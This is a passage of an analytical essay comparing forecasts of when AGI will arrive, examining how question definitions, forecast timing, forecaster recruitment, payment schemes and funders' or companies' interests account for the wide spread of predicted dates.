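The prices also imply, oddly, that an announcement by OpenAI becomes less likely after 2026. The 15% chance for the last eight or nine months of 2026 is equivalent to roughly 20% a year. If OpenAI makes no announcement in that time, the implied chance is about 13% a year from 2027 to 2029. AI will presumably be more capable in 2029 than in 2026, so a forecast of its ability should show the chance rising. A falling chance makes more sense as a forecast of a company's publicity, though thin trading could produce the same pattern.

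Polymarket's version relies on a consensus of press reports. Approved users propose the outcome, and if someone disputes it, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote. If OpenAI's chief executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, Kalshi's staff and Polymarket's voters could disagree about whether that counted.

### The same payer with a different definition

Changing the definition can move a forecast by decades even when the funder stays the same. The clearest example is the 69-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates, because the team assigned the questions at random. The Metaculus comparison is less controlled, but its two questions have the same host, the same main funder and a similar crowd, and their dates are more than five years apart. The harder question requires the system to assemble a model car from written instructions, among other things, while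 Anthropic and the panel don't require any physical skill.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), estimates that the framing of a question can shift the forecast date of AGI by 10 to 15 years, even within one definition. It concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. Language models drafted the report and researchers checked it.

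The Forecasting Research Institute describes its question in two ways. The main text of its post uses the definition in the table, but a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Beating the best human is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but a system is easier to build if it can cost any amount, so it isn't obvious which wording would give the later date.

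Some forecasters avoid the problem by not defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examines the latest *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October. The report ends with nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last is just "AGI 2027." Benaich grades his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. To grade the AGI prediction, he will have to choose a definition after seeing what happened. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in both the forecast and the grade.

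### How quickly forecasts go out of date

The forecasts in the table were made up to three years apart, and forecasts in this field can change considerably within months. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, while their employer and the milestone stayed the same.

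Part of the change came from new data. They had estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo shortened that to four. But he also lowered his requirement. He had thought an AI would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, before it could replace the engineers. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by roughly six months on a simple extrapolation.

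The group had previously moved its forecast in the other direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. That change to the model shifted the forecast date more than the group's later revision in response to three months of news.

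Most other forecasters have moved toward earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five groups of experts it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on questions like the two on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. They treat agreement between separate methods as stronger evidence than any one forecast. That is reasonable, but the methods aren't fully independent, because survey respondents, bettors and modelers all see the same benchmark results and read one another's predictions.

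The AI Impacts date is the oldest in the table and probably the most outdated. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median researcher in the survey's next wave, in December 2024, thought AI would take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Many of those researchers would presumably give earlier dates for AGI if asked again today.

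The panel's survey wave is newer, but it also closed before that result. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought even superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A reporter can choose whom to quote, so this doesn't show that the panel's median has moved. Panelists can also be slow to change their minds. When they rated AI's likely importance again after nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer.

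### Different people, same question

Experts and superforecasters on the panel answered the same AGI question in the same weeks, under the same rules. Both groups gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, although superforecasters had been the more cautious group about AI in the 2022 tournament.

The institute pays superforecasters half as much per survey, so this comparison varies both the fee and the type of forecaster. The simpler explanation is that neither had much effect on the forecasts for this question, though two large effects could in theory have cancelled out.

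Members of the public differed more from superforecasters and experts than those two groups did from each other. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. So recruitment matters, but a sponsor would have to recruit well beyond specialists and practiced forecasters to see a gap of even nine years.

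Individuals within a group disagree far more than the medians suggest. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the panel's early forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. These experts all had the same sponsor and fee.

Superforecasters have also given much later dates elsewhere. *Futures of Intelligence* cites a panel of 43 who gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The superforecasters on the institute's panel gave it a 40% chance by 2047, 23 years sooner. The two panels had similar skills, so most of the difference probably comes from when and how they were asked.

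### Money, points and flat fees

Kalshi and Polymarket are the only two markets that can be closely compared on the same event, and their forecasts agree. If traders thought the event equally likely at any time in the rest of 2026, Kalshi's 15% would have fallen to about 12.5% by early June, when Polymarket stood at 12%. The exchanges' different owners, fees and settlement methods don't seem to have changed the forecast much. But both pay in real money, so their agreement doesn't show what traders would forecast with no money at stake.

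Nobody has made the equivalent comparison between bettors and unpaid forecasters, because Metaculus volunteers were asked about a set of tests and the bettors about a press statement. The different definitions also affect scoring. A panelist who wants an accuracy prize has to predict when colleagues will agree that AGI exists, and some of them may take years to accept it. That could push the panel's date later than a forecast of the technology itself. AI Impacts' respondents were not scored, while the cost of tying up money until 2030 can distort Kalshi's prices.

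Metaculus could easily measure how money affects forecasts by copying the Kalshi contract word for word. If its volunteers gave 20% where Kalshi's bettors gave 44%, the main explanations would be the rewards and the kinds of people they attract, since the rules and the date would be the same.

### Would a company gain from an early date?

Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, earlier than any of the medians in the table. The company sells AI and could profit from the prediction in several ways. Investors value profits more the sooner they arrive. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit in 2027 is worth about 2.6 times as much today as the same profit in 2037. An early date may also attract engineers who want to be present for the breakthrough and customers who fear falling behind. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quotes a complaint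 in The Economist that grand claims about AI are made with marketing in mind.

The usual objection is that forecasting an early date invites regulation. A government that expects a machine as capable as a Nobel Prize winner within two years has good reason to test it, restrict it or decide who may own it. A company interested only in profit might prefer officials to believe that AI is ordinary software. The objection is fair, but it is weaker for Anthropic than for most companies because Anthropic has asked for some of this regulation. It recommended to the White House government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports and far more electricity for data centers. An early date made all three more urgent, and the extra electricity would directly help the company grow.

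AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions about AI. By early September, only one of the five predictions it had settled had proved correct. Three of the four wrong ones came from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The penalty for being wrong seems to have been small, since bettors still expected Amodei's company, Anthropic, to go public at more than $1.5 trillion.

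Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and experts somewhat less. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders were more accurate and only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

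The two records are compatible, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. The Ledger also looks for the most publicized predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Todd has a stake in the result, having argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he also lists his own misses. Progress was unusually fast throughout the 18 months, so anyone who habitually says "soon" would have scored well, whether they said it from inside knowledge or to boost sales.

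People who don't sell AI have also given early dates. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now works at a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI. His group's *AI 2027* scenario, published a month after Anthropic made its prediction, had AI taking over coding in 2027. Such a group may still gain attention from an alarming date. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions, although a shared employer could still shift everyone's forecasts somewhat in one direction.

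The deadline for Anthropic's prediction is approaching, and AI can do some of what the company described, including solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. But Anthropic didn't specify who would judge the claim about "most disciplines" or how it would be tested, so in the spring of 2027 the company and its critics could each claim to have been right.

### How much of the spread comes from funding

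Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, has helped pay for Metaculus, the expert panel and AI Impacts. The dates from these three projects run from February 2028 to 2116, a range of 88 years. Adding the company's date extends the range by little more than a year. Nearly all of the spread is therefore found among forecasts that share a funder, so differences between funders aren't needed to explain that part of it.

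That calculation somewhat understates how early Anthropic's forecast is, since its "powerful AI" is far more demanding than Metaculus's "weakly general AI." Anthropic's date is about six years earlier than Metaculus's date for "general AI" and about 30 years earlier than the date at which the panel's experts reach 50%. The company's interest could explain at most those gaps. But they could also arise because the Metaculus question includes robotics, the panel has to agree that AGI exists, and Anthropic's staff see models that outsiders don't. No available comparison separates these explanations from self-interest, so nobody can firmly attribute any of the spread to a funder's influence on the answers.

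Funding's effect on the choice of question is better documented. Exchanges need outcomes they can check quickly, such as a statement from OpenAI, which rules out a survey of what AI can do in every office job. The institute had its panel judge the outcome so that it could reward accuracy. AI Impacts never planned to score its respondents, so it could ask about every task. In each case, how the organization paid for answers limited what it could ask, and the wording of the question then changed the result more than any difference between experts and superforecasters did.
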